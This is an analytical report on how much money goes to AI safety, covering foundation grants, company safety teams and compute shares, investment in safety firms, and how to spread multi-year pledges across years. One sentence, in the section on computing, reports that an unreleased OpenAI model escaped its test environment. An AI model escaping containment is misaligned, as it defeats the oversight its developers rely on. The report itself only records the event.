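Some money appears in more than one row. AISTOF, a fund with several donors, made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund's platform, which is about 30 per cent of Manifund's figure for that year. As it closes down, LTFF is putting about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. In 2025, Coefficient Giving granted BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and it has since paid BlueDot to take over a programme of career grants. Much of BlueDot's $11 million may therefore already be in Coefficient Giving's figures.

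Dustin Moskovitz also gives outside Coefficient Giving, which complicates the count further. He is funding $29.03 million of SFF's main 2026 round and planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. It is unclear from the Bulletin whether any of this is also included in Coefficient Giving's $1 billion. If all of it is, and all of BlueDot's grants use Coefficient Giving's money, the known overlaps for 2026 come to about $50 million, or less than 3 per cent of the sum. This supports Manifund's statement that double counting shouldn't change the overall picture much, and the guesses about the largest funders affect the total far more.

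Manifund says it counts only AI safety funding, but its rows for Macroscopic, SFF and Coefficient Giving include money for other causes. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, also funds animal welfare and work on reasoning and democracy, and its "up to $100 million" covers all of its giving.

Omissions lower the total. The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors for work in Europe and Asia, has no figure for 2025, although it raised and spent over $30 million in its first 18 months. The Bulletin lists FLI's $7.08 million only among funders outside the table, though FLI gave more than Manifund. Founders Pledge made five AI grants in the first half of 2026 and has no entry.

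Totals of AI safety grants usually leave out election spending because donors give that money to campaigns and political committees, not to research organisations. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports on the growth of this spending before the American elections of November 2026. An estimator who defines safety spending broadly might include it, but would need election filings.

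Foundations' grant lists also leave out gifts from private individuals. In 2021, for example, an anonymous cryptocurrency donor gave $15.6 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations. Smaller donors are hard to add without double counting, because many of them give through funds such as LTFF that already have their own rows.

### What Trace adds

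Manifund's other source, the database Trace, lists individual grants. It combines data from funders' websites, American charities' tax returns, donors' own pages, announcements by recipients and older donation databases. Automated programs regularly update the data from most of these sources.

Trace is useful for finding who paid whom, but its total changes quickly enough that a quoted figure needs a date. When Manifund announced Trace in August 2026, the total was $2.8 billion across more than 4,500 grants. By 1 November it had risen by a quarter, to $3.5 billion, with only about 400 more grants. Some of that increase must be new giving, since Coefficient Giving alone committed $352 million to AI work in August. The rest is probably older money that Manifund hadn't found before.

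Trace includes many grants for animal welfare and other causes because they were in the lists that Manifund imported. Filtering the database by cause means relying on labels that were mostly assigned by AI. One mislabeled large grant can affect the total more than hundreds of correctly labeled small ones. BlueDot's 1,181 "rapid grants" total about $3.5 million, while Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million. The best way to check a filtered list is to start with its largest entries.

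For funders that don't report their donations, Trace gives what Manifund calls best guesses, on the principle that a rough number is more useful than none. Trace estimates that AISTOF has given $47 million since it began in 2023, but itemises only 9 per cent of that and covers the remaining $43 million or so with lump estimates. Manifund's figures for AISTOF's giving in 2026 are also uncertain, with $25 million in Trace and $40 million, based on private communications, in the Bulletin.

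Using several sources also makes duplicates likely. Suppose a foundation approves a grant of $1 million in November 2025 and pays half of it in December. Its website lists $1 million for 2025, its tax return lists $500,000, and the recipient announces $1 million in January 2026. All three records describe the same grant, but a program that looks for exact matches would not link them because the amounts and years differ. Manifund has published the code and data, so anyone estimating the total can check how Trace handles such cases.

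Even a fund's own database can be incomplete. LTFF's public database lists 700 grants worth $30.6 million since 2017, while a chart on the same organisation's website shows 823 grants worth $35.5 million. An estimator who used only the database would miss 14 per cent of the money. Both sources show 20 grants worth $1,156,340 for 2025, so the gap must come from other years.

### One funder, several totals

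Because of Coefficient Giving's size, the choice of its figure largely decides the total. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety alone, by its own account | 46 | 157 |
| AI safety grants in the January 2025 overview | 63.6 | – |
| Public list of the Navigating Transformative AI Fund | – | 324.3 |
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building, by its own account | 168 | 351 |
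| Public lists of the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and the GCR Opportunities Fund | – | 409.3 |
| Giving to all causes | – | over 1,000 |

The own-account figures for technical safety come from the chief executive's letter. The wider figures come from Coefficient Giving's September 2026 post, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. "Field-building" means helping more people and organisations work on a problem, for example through training programmes, events and shared offices. "GCR" stands for global catastrophic risks.

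For 2024, the overview's figure is $104.4 million below the funder's own total of $168 million. Much of the difference is probably due to scope. Technical safety received $46 million of the funder's total, and the other $122 million went to security and field-building. The overview was meant to cover research on risks from advanced AI, so it may have left out many grants for courses, conferences and student groups. If it included all $46 million in technical grants, it included only $17.6 million of the rest.

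Timing probably explains part of the difference too. The overview uses 2024 data collected in January 2025, and foundations often publish grants months after approving them. Coefficient Giving's public lists for 2025 were still changing in the autumn of 2026. In the two weeks before 1 October, the 2025 total for the GCR Opportunities Fund fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because Coefficient Giving moved some grants to other dates or categories. The overview also removes gifts to LTFF, but this explains little of the difference because those gifts came to only $3.1 million in 2023.

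The published sources don't show exactly how much of the $104.4 million is due to scope, to publication delay, and to grants that Coefficient Giving never published. An estimator could narrow this down by applying the overview's filter to today's list of 2024 grants. If the total were still near $63.6 million, publication delay could not explain much of the $104.4 million.

Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2025, $351 million, is $26.7 million higher than the total from the public list of its main AI fund. Some of the difference may be field-building grants in the GCR Opportunities Fund, but unpublished grants probably account for some of it too. According to the letter, Coefficient Giving made more than 200 technical safety grants in 2025. The main AI fund's public list has only 189 grants for that year, even though the fund also pays for other work on AI.

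The evidence of unpublished grants is stronger for 2026. By mid-October, the two funds' public lists for the year came to $286.9 million, less than the $352 million that Coefficient Giving says it committed to AI safety, security and field-building in August alone. Manifund found that three grants in the September post, totalling about $240 million, were missing from the public database. They were $160 million for the new alignment research organisation Resolution, more than $70 million for the research laboratory Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety.

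The remaining difference for 2025 is between $351 million and the $409.3 million in the Bulletin. The larger figure includes $85 million from the GCR Opportunities Fund, some of whose grants have little to do with AI. If Coefficient Giving had published every relevant grant, $26.7 million of the fund's money would have gone to AI work counted in Coefficient Giving's own total, and $58.3 million to other purposes. If that $26.7 million instead consisted entirely of unpublished grants, none of the $85 million would belong in the AI total. The amount that belongs there is probably between zero and $26.7 million.

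The $351 million is the best figure for Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding in 2025, because it includes unpublished grants and leaves out grants for other catastrophic risks, but nobody outside the organisation can check it. An estimator who needs a total that others can reproduce should use the $324.3 million and note that it is incomplete.

Using different kinds of figures for different years makes funding appear to grow more than it did. Coefficient Giving's funding appears to have grown more than sixfold if the overview's $63.6 million for 2024 is compared with the Bulletin's $409 million for 2025. By the organisation's own definition, it roughly doubled. Funding for technical safety alone more than tripled, from a lower base.

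Coefficient Giving says it is on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, security and field-building in 2026, and at least another $150 million to biosecurity. The Bulletin uses a figure of $1 billion for catastrophic risks of all kinds. If Coefficient Giving meets its target, the Bulletin's figure may be slightly low even for AI alone.

### SFF and Longview

The figures for SFF differ almost as much. The overview found $19.86 million of SFF grants in 2024 and counted $13.2 million of that as AI safety. SFF's website gives $41 million for 2024 and $33 million for 2023. The overview's figure for 2023, $30 million for AI alone, is much closer to SFF's, which suggests that the overview missed some grants in 2024. SFF often holds more than one round a year and makes faster grants between rounds. The overview may have used only the main round that SFF had published by January 2025.

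SFF's published amounts are also recommendations, which can change. The fund has lowered its total for the main 2026 round by about $1.4 million since announcing it. In October 2026 it withdrew one recommendation because of the recipient's public statements, although it had already paid part of the money.

Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors and has comparatively little money of its own. It says it "directed" over $75 million in 2025, and a staff member said over $60 million of that was for AI safety, more than twice the 2024 figure. Money that an adviser directs may also appear in the accounts of the donor or of a fund the donor gave to. Coefficient Giving, for example, directed over $200 million in 2025 from donors other than its main partner. If a Longview client gave to one of Coefficient Giving's funds on Longview's advice, both organisations could truthfully say they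 directed the gift.

### A more consistent count for 2024 and 2025

The table below, in millions of dollars, combines the figures that come closest to sharing a definition. It leaves out governments and companies, counts only the AI share of SFF's grants, and subtracts AISTOF's grants from Manifund's total for 2025.

| Funder | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 168 | 351 |
| Longview Philanthropy | about 30 | 60 |
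| SFF, AI only | 27–35 | 29 |
| Macroscopic | no figure | 30 |
| AISTOF | no figure | 15 |
| Schmidt Sciences | no figure | 10 |
| FLI | 5 | 7 |
| Manifund | 1.5 | 4 |
| LTFF | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 236–244 | 507 |

For SFF in 2024, the range comes from multiplying the $41 million by AI shares of two thirds and 86 per cent. The 2024 total is too low because it has no figure for three funders, though Trace's estimates imply that AISTOF gave at most about $7 million in total before 2025. The 2025 total leaves out Astralis and most individual donors but includes any money Macroscopic gave to other causes.

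The funders with figures for both years gave about 1.9 times as much in 2025 as in 2024. The Bulletin's figure of $566.2 million is more than five times the overview's $111.2 million, mostly because their methods differ.

Many of these amounts are commitments that recipients will spend over several years, and the totals don't include what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

### Counting what safety organisations spend

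An estimator can also start from the organisations that receive the money. The best-known recent example is in Benaich's *State of AI Report 2025* (2025), a yearly industry survey by an investor in AI companies. According to a summary in Air Street Press, his firm's publication, the 11 major American safety organisations would together spend $133 million in 2025, "less than frontier labs burn in a day". The survey came out in October 2025, so the figure is partly a forecast.

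The $133 million is less than Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants alone that year. Both figures can be right because funders also support universities, individuals, smaller groups and organisations outside the United States. A grant approved in 2025 may also pay for work until 2027 or later, while the survey's figure covers one year's spending.

Staff numbers confirm that the 11 organisations are only part of the field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy. Dividing $133 million among all 1,100 would give $121,000 each, too little to cover salaries, offices and computing in most research organisations. At an assumed $300,000 per person, the field would cost $330 million a year. Some of these people may work for companies or governments, so the $330 million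 isn't an estimate of philanthropic spending, but it shows how much a list of 11 organisations can leave out.

To spend the safety organisations' yearly budget of $133 million every day, frontier laboratories would have to spend about $48.5 billion a year. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on computing in 2025, and Anthropic's projected expenses were $9.7 billion. Together that is $26 billion, or $71 million a day, so the safety organisations' yearly budget would cover almost two days of that spending. To reach $48.5 billion, OpenAI's other costs and the AI laboratories of Google, Meta and xAI would have to add at least $22.5 billion. That is plausible, but none of these companies publishes the figures needed to confirm it.

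The word "burn" is also a problem, because investors normally use it for the cash a company spends beyond what it earns. Anthropic's projected loss of $5.2 billion for 2025 is about $14 million a day by that measure, so the budget of the 11 organisations would cover more than nine days of Anthropic's losses. The claim is much more plausible if "burn" means all spending by all the leading laboratories.

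A different comparison, with spending on data centres, works even better. AIAIAI.FYI's *How much money is going into AI* adds up the cash capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta from their filings, for a total of $376.1 billion in 2025. At just over $1 billion a day, the four companies spent $133 million about every three hours. But only part of the capacity this buys is for frontier laboratories.

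OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, or $137 million a day, which is more than the 11 surveyed safety organisations' combined budgets for all of 2025. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), the next edition of the survey, was published on 8 October and is the natural place to look for a matching safety figure. Without one, comparing 2025 safety budgets with 2026 computing costs would be misleading, because safety organisations have also grown quickly. Redwood Research's new grant is worth more than $35 million a year, Epoch AI's latest renewal adds almost $23 million a year ($68 million over three years), and Resolution's $160 million grant is larger than the 11 organisations' combined 2025 budgets.

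## Safety work paid for by companies and investors

Lists of grants leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. No leading developer publishes a safety budget, so company spending is the largest unknown in the safety total. Under plausible assumptions, it was between $66 million and nearly $1 billion in 2025. The low figure is 13 per cent of what private donors gave that year, on a consistent count, and the high figure is almost twice what they gave.

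Company accounts don't narrow the range, because they combine the pay of safety staff with everyone else's.

### The headcount formula

Outsiders usually start from the number of people:

yearly cost = people on safety teams × average salary × multiplier for other costs

The multiplier covers payroll taxes, health insurance, pensions, offices, travel and some computing. With a multiplier of two, a team of 20 people each earning $300,000 costs $12 million a year.

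The overview of AI safety funding that supplied the $111.2 million total for 2024 also used this formula in its original 2023 version. It based its multiplier of about two on the tax returns of two safety nonprofits. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research.

| Company | All staff | Safety team | Median salary | Cost per person | Yearly cost |
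|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 1,722 | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1.6–15 million |
| OpenAI | 1,268 | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $2.9–20 million |
| Anthropic | 164 | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $6.2–32 million |
| Conjecture | 21 | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.2–5.5 million |

The author entered these ranges into Guesstimate, a tool that repeatedly draws a random value from each range and adds them up. This gave $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Adding the four low ends and the four high ends gives a wider range, $12 million to $73 million, because it assumes that all four companies are at the same extreme at once, which is unlikely. Multiplying the middle of each team-size range by the cost per person and adding the results gives $30.5 million, close to the published figure.

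The calculation estimates what these teams would cost if they were nonprofits like Redwood Research, which is slightly different from what people usually quote it for. A company's safety researchers probably use far more computing than a nonprofit's, so the author called the estimate conservative. It is also badly out of date, since Anthropic had only 164 employees at the time.

### Counting the staff

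The *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the most detailed public list of people in the field, estimates a total of about 1,100 full-time equivalents, up from 400 in 2022. It identified organisations through Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then checked their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety.

Readers objected to the choice of companies. One, who works at a Cambridge research centre on the list, objected that the analysis included Google DeepMind but not Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and said it should include all such companies or none. The author promised to add more companies. The technical list now has 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and five at Meta. The non-technical list has ten each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but no entry for Anthropic, and xAI is on neither list.

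Excluding all four companies would reduce the technical total from 620 active staff to 530. Anyone who estimates the whole field's spending from headcount and then adds company budgets should exclude them to avoid counting the same people twice.

Another reader argued that the analysis measures how many people work at organisations that call themselves safety organisations. It misses academics who do safety research under another name and company researchers who split their time between alignment and ordinary model testing. It also counts some people who do other work. The reader from Cambridge thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's 25 listed staff worked on subjects relevant to advanced AI. The analysis also has small errors, such as two entries for Apart Research in the technical list, one with ten people and one with 40.

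*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column from March 2026, reports a much larger count of company staff. The companies had declined to give Olson staff figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate them. According to Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Glass.ai estimated that 373 people worked full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees, so safety staff made up about 3.4 per cent.

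Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety-related work, which included security and protecting users' mental health. It also counted some people with general titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which are schemes that pay people for finding flaws. Bug bounty participants are not full-time staff, so giving each of them a full salary overstates the cost. But the search misses anyone whose safety work does not appear online.

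OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the numbers were too low, but none offered better ones. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that the estimate of 119 safety staff "materially understates" the true number. Anthropic may well be right, but an estimator can't use its claim without knowing what share of their time those teams spend on safety.

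Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff at Anthropic, about three times the 40 in the field growth analysis. The field growth analysis counted technical safety researchers, while Glass.ai looked for anyone who might be making AI safer for users. The two counts were six months apart, but hiring in that time can't plausibly explain most of the gap.

Headcounts also go out of date quickly. Fortune (2024) named eight people who had left OpenAI in an exodus of safety researchers, in addition to the two heads of its best-known safety team. In summer 2026 OpenAI broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, citing the Financial Times. Senior staff in other teams took over areas such as biological and cyber risk. A count based on team names would fall after such a change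 even if the amount of safety work stayed the same.

### The formula for 2025 and 2026

There is less evidence about pay than about staff. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, a June 2026 issue of the newsletter Transformer, reports that American professors of philosophy, political science and economics have median salaries of $80,000 to $124,000, and that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. That implies roughly $240,000 to $370,000 for a junior post outside technical research. The low cases below use $300,000, and the high cases use $500,000, a guess at the average for a team with many senior researchers. Neither figure includes company shares, which can be worth more than the salary.

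The low cases use the 110 people that the field growth analysis lists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. The high cases use Olson's count of 373. Each count covers only one of the two years, so the table estimates the other year using the 21 per cent yearly growth in technical staff that the field growth analysis found.

| Case | People | Salary | Multiplier | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
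| 2025, low | 110 | $300,000 | 2 | $66 million |
| 2025, high | 308 | $500,000 | 2 | $308 million |
| 2026, low | 133 | $300,000 | 2 | $80 million |
| 2026, high | 373 | $500,000 | 2 | $373 million |

These cases imply a cost of $600,000 to $1 million per person. AISI's budget is as much as $870,000 per technical employee, so the range looks reasonable for an organisation that tests large models but doesn't train them. The multiplier matters almost as much as the headcount. Redwood's multiplier of 3.3 would raise the high case for 2026 to $615 million, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 1.6 would reduce the low case for 2025 to $53 million.

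Estimates of companies' safety spending rose almost twelvefold, from $32 million in the 2023 figure to $373 million for 2026, but much of the increase comes from a change in method. A wide search for anyone in a safety role replaced a guess about core research teams.

### Computing for safety research

The formula's worst omission is the cost of computing. Safety researchers at a frontier developer may train models, test them at length and run other models to check the results, and a multiplier based on nonprofit tax returns can't account for the chips this work requires.

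OpenAI made the best-known corporate promise to fund safety work in July 2023, when it set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people. It said it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured to this work over the next four years. Less than a year later, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned, and OpenAI had disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people.

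*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received anything close to 20 per cent of the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Leike also said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for computing. The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Most said access got worse after the failed attempt to remove chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, but one said the team had been short from the start.

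The promise is hard to convert into dollars. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or very little until the last year. The promise also covered only computing that OpenAI had already secured. If that computing was worth $1 billion, a fifth of it would be $200 million, or $50 million a year for four years. That would have been 1 per cent of the about $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, and 0.6 per cent of the $8 billion it spent in 2025. The phrase "20 per cent of computing" would therefore have been misleading even if OpenAI had kept its promise.

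In a letter later in 2024, OpenAI said it was still upholding the commitment, which it now described as covering safety work across the company. Critics objected that the original announcement had introduced the new team and the 20 per cent in the same sentence. The wider reading makes the commitment much easier to meet, because testing and monitoring that the company needed anyway could count towards it.

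In September 2026, Anthropic published the first useful figure from a leading developer. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, for Reuters, reports that about 6 per cent of the computing Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. For research that AI systems did on their own, the share was 12 per cent. If computing advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so both shares are conservative. Anthropic also warns that computing is an imperfect measure of safety investment because some safety research depends more on human expertise, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

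One week is a small sample, and a company chooses which week to publish. Research computing can also change sharply when a large training run starts or ends. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the share as one of several measures that outside evaluators will monitor from inside the company. Their monitoring would make later figures more trustworthy.

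If the share had also been 6 per cent in 2025, when Anthropic was due to spend $4.1 billion on research and training, its safety computing would have cost $246 million, nearly eight times the 2023 estimate for all four companies.

A multiplier of two already includes some computing, so an estimate that adds computing separately should use a lower one. With 308 people paid $500,000 each and a multiplier of 1.5, staff at the main developers cost $231 million in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $12.1 billion on research computing that year. If 6 per cent of that went to safety, it adds $726 million, for a total of $957 million. This excludes any safety computing at Google, Meta or xAI. The estimate is weak because it assumes that OpenAI's share matched Anthropic's. If the share were 1 per cent at both companies, the computing would have cost $121 million and the total would be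 $352 million.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused some frontier training and moved resources towards safety in August 2026, after an unreleased model had escaped its test environment. OpenAI also made a disclosure about its monitoring that year. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the new monitoring needs about a fifth more computing. On that basis, every $1 billion of monitored work would cost another $200 million. This is a running cost of using models safely and is separate from the 20 per cent that OpenAI promised its researchers in 2023.

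The pause itself also had a cost, in later products and lost revenue, which no headcount or computing share would include.

Gan describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to require companies to reserve minimum shares of their computing for transparent safety research and for customers. Such a rule would need to define safety research strictly enough that a company couldn't meet its minimum by relabelling product work.

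### What counts as safety inside a company

Classification matters more here than in grant lists because much of the work serves customers too.

Content filters are usually small models that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Blocking instructions for biological weapons counts as safety work even under a narrow definition, while blocking insults counts only under a broad one, and the same filter may do both. Anthropic spent an estimated $2.7 billion on serving users in 2025. If filters used 5 per cent of that, counting them all as safety work would add $135 million to estimated safety spending.

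A broad count of safety spending can reasonably include security staff, although they also protect the company's own secrets. The case for including engineers who make a product more reliable is weaker, because customers pay directly for fewer errors. If each engineer costs $1 million, counting 50 of either kind adds $50 million to the total.

Training on human feedback makes models both better behaved and easier to sell. Anthropic counts evenly mixed work as capability, so it would probably leave much of this training out of its safety total. If such work took another 5 per cent of Anthropic's research computing, counting all of it as safety would add $205 million, and counting half would add about $103 million.

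The table shows how much each choice adds to a safety total, in millions of dollars. The 5 per cent shares are illustrations, since neither company publishes its actual share.

| Choice | Amount added | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Use Glass.ai's 119 staff at Anthropic instead of 40 | 79 | $1 million per person |
| Include Anthropic's safety computing | 246 | 6% of $4.1 billion |
| Include its content filters | 135 | Assumed 5% of $2.7 billion |
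| Include its evenly mixed research | 205 | Assumed 5% of $4.1 billion |
| Include 50 security or reliability engineers | 50 | $1 million per person |
| Include OpenAI's new monitoring | 200 | For each $1 billion of monitored work |

### Companies founded in the name of safety

The total for safety spending would be much larger if it included everything Anthropic spends. Dario Amodei and colleagues left OpenAI to found the company in 2021 as a more safety-focused developer. Someone who believes that a careful company at the frontier makes the whole industry safer might argue that all of its spending serves that purpose. Many safety researchers also work there, including, by one informal count, about 55 per cent of the safety talent in the effective altruism movement.

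Counting all of Anthropic's spending as safety spending would add $9.7 billion for 2025, about 19 times what private donors gave to AI safety that year. The argument for doing so is based on the company's effect on the world, but even if it is correct, it does not make the money safety spending. Most of the money went to training and running commercial models. Anthropic attributes only 6 per cent of its research computing to safety, and that share is a better guide to its safety spending than its founding purpose. The company's remaining costs are capabilities spending, and anyone who counted them as safety spending would also have to subtract them from the capabilities total.

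Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, is harder to classify. Its only stated aim is to build a safe superintelligence, so it has no ordinary products to separate from its research. It raised $1 billion in 2024, more than four times what private donors gave to AI safety that year. But a company that is building a superintelligence is working on capabilities by any usual definition, however carefully it does so. Without a breakdown of its spending, it is sensible to count its money as capabilities funding and mention it separately. Counting half of the $1 billion as safety funding would be arbitrary and would still roughly triple the safety total for 2024.

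### Venture capital for safety companies

Investors also fund companies that sell safety testing, monitoring and related tools. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* counts $369 million invested in these companies in 2024, $626 million in 2025 and $439 million in 2026 up to May. The count covers disclosed share sales of at least $300,000 by companies whose main business is reducing harm from AI systems. New Market Pitch sells research on this market and has a commercial interest in making it look active, so its totals need checking.

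The total for 2026 is the easiest to check because it covers only nine deals. LMArena and Goodfire each raised $150 million, WitnessAI $58 million, JetStream Security $34 million and Fiddler AI $30 million. Four smaller deals add about $17 million in total.

LMArena is best known for ranking chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The rankings mostly measure quality, and a developer can use them to make its next model more popular. Leaving LMArena out reduces the 2026 total by about a third. WitnessAI and Fiddler AI help businesses monitor the AI systems they use, which fits a broad definition of safety better than a narrow one. Goodfire studies how models work internally and appears in the field growth analysis with 29 people. A narrow count might include only Goodfire, at $150 million.

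Estimators seldom add this money to grants, although doing so would have raised the 2025 total from $507 million to over $1.1 billion. Investors expect a return, so they fund products that businesses will buy and put little into research that protects everyone but has no customer. The companies also spend part of the money on sales and marketing. Most of them describe themselves as AI companies, so Quid's investment data probably include the same deals, which would put the money in both totals.

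But some of the money pays for real safety research, so leaving it all out makes the safety total too low. The 2023 overview counted staff costs instead of investment. Conjecture, a London company that worked on alignment, had raised $25 million from investors, but the overview counted only the estimated cost of its safety team, $1.2 million to $5.5 million a year. By the same method, Goodfire's 29 people would cost $17 million to $29 million a year, using the costs per person from the low and high cases. That annual figure is much more comparable to yearly grants than a $150 million investment is.

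## Assigning pledges and multi-year commitments to a year

Goodfire received its $150 million in one year, but the money will pay for several years of work. The same is true of many large sums for both AI capabilities and AI safety. Estimators get annual totals wrong when they enter the whole amount in the year it was announced, or count a plan as money spent. The right entry depends on what the funder has done so far.

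| What the funder has done | How to enter it |
|---|---|
| Announced a pledge | Leave it out of the yearly total and list it separately until the funder approves particular grants |
| Approved a grant for several years | Divide it over its term, or enter all of it in the year of approval in a total that counts only commitments |
| Paid money | Enter it in the year of payment, in a total that counts only payments |
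| Given goods or services | Value them at what the recipient would otherwise have paid, spread them over the years of delivery, and keep them on a separate line |

When funding is growing, commitments exceed spending in the same year. For example, if a funder approves a three-year grant of $30 million every January from 2025 to 2027, it commits $30 million in each of those years and nothing in 2028. If the recipients spend each grant evenly, they spend $10 million in 2025, $20 million in 2026, $30 million in 2027 and $20 million in 2028. Most of the $507 million that private donors gave to AI safety in 2025 consists of commitments, so safety organisations probably spent less than that during the year.

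Some pledges also depend on what other people do. Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons on condition that other funders put in another $10 million. According to Manifund, SFF has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting a scheme in which frontier laboratories inspect each other under independent supervision. SFF pays nothing if nobody wins, so the prize belongs in a yearly total only once there is a winner.

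### The OpenAI Foundation

In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion for health research and "AI resilience". AI resilience includes the safety of AI models, but also computer security, defences against biological threats and AI's effects on young people. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the pledge had no time frame, and the OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* says only that the money will come "in the years ahead". Spread evenly, the pledge would come to $2.5 billion a year over ten years or $1 billion a year over 25. Without a term or a split between the two areas, it can't be converted into a yearly figure for safety.

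The Foundation's earlier giving was much smaller; it paid out about $7.6 million in 2024. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) identifies two safety grants within that total, $1 million for an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 for research at the University of California, Berkeley. Meridian was running the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund at the time, so the first grant may already be counted in that fund's row of the 2024 overview. The second may be one of OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, which have their own row.

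The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Almost all of that was the $40.5 million for 208 community groups described in the Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. None of it was safety funding, so Manifund is right to count zero for 2025, even though the Foundation made its $25 billion pledge that year.

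On 24 March 2026, the Foundation promised at least $1 billion on a faster schedule. Observer describes this as money for "this year", but WTOP News and the Foundation both say "over the next year", which runs into March 2027. If $1 billion were spent evenly over that period, about $770 million would fall in 2026.

In June the OpenAI Foundation said it was working to finalise more than $130 million of AI resilience grants. By late September it had announced seven commitments worth $815 million across all its programmes, approved agreements for over $750 million of grants and paid out nearly $200 million. Inside Philanthropy, whose figures Manifund relays, notes that the $1 billion goal counts approved agreements, so the Foundation can meet it long before paying out that much.

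It may already have done so. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported in early December that the Foundation had approved $1 billion over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million. 钛媒体's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* gives the same figures, but both articles relay other reports, possibly the same one, so the second adds little confirmation.

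Much of this money is for other causes:

- The Foundation's first life sciences grants came to $100 million.
- Its health data programme has more than $125 million, according to Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*.
- The Insider's *Фонд OpenAI выделит $250 млн на исследования об адаптации работников* reports $250 million for helping workers and economies adapt to AI.
- Another $50 million went to 163 community nonprofits, as the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced.

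These four total $525 million. The Foundation also has a $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation to improve city services, though the headline amount doesn't show how much each partner pays.

For a 2026 count of commitments, $130 million is the best entry because it is the only safety-related amount the Foundation has disclosed. By 1 November the Foundation hadn't published a list of the grants, and a narrow count would have to exclude some of them. Manifund's $250 million is a guess at the full-year total. A count of payments would be much lower. If resilience grants made up the same share of payments as of approvals ($130 million of $750 million), the Foundation had paid about $35 million for resilience by late September.

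### Grants that last several years

*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* doesn't break the total down by funder, but suppose that $28.7 million came from Coefficient Giving as a three-year grant, or just under $9.6 million a year. If the grant began in July 2025, the estimator would enter $4.8 million for 2025, $9.6 million for each of the next two years and $4.8 million for 2028. Entering the whole grant in 2025 would raise that year's figure by almost $24 million and leave nothing for the later years.

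Dividing a multi-year commitment evenly across its years only approximates annual spending. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 to more than 30 researchers in a year. If its costs are proportional to its number of researchers, and that number averages 22.5 in the first year and 30 in the second and third, it would spend $7.8 million in the first year and $10.4 million in each of the next two.

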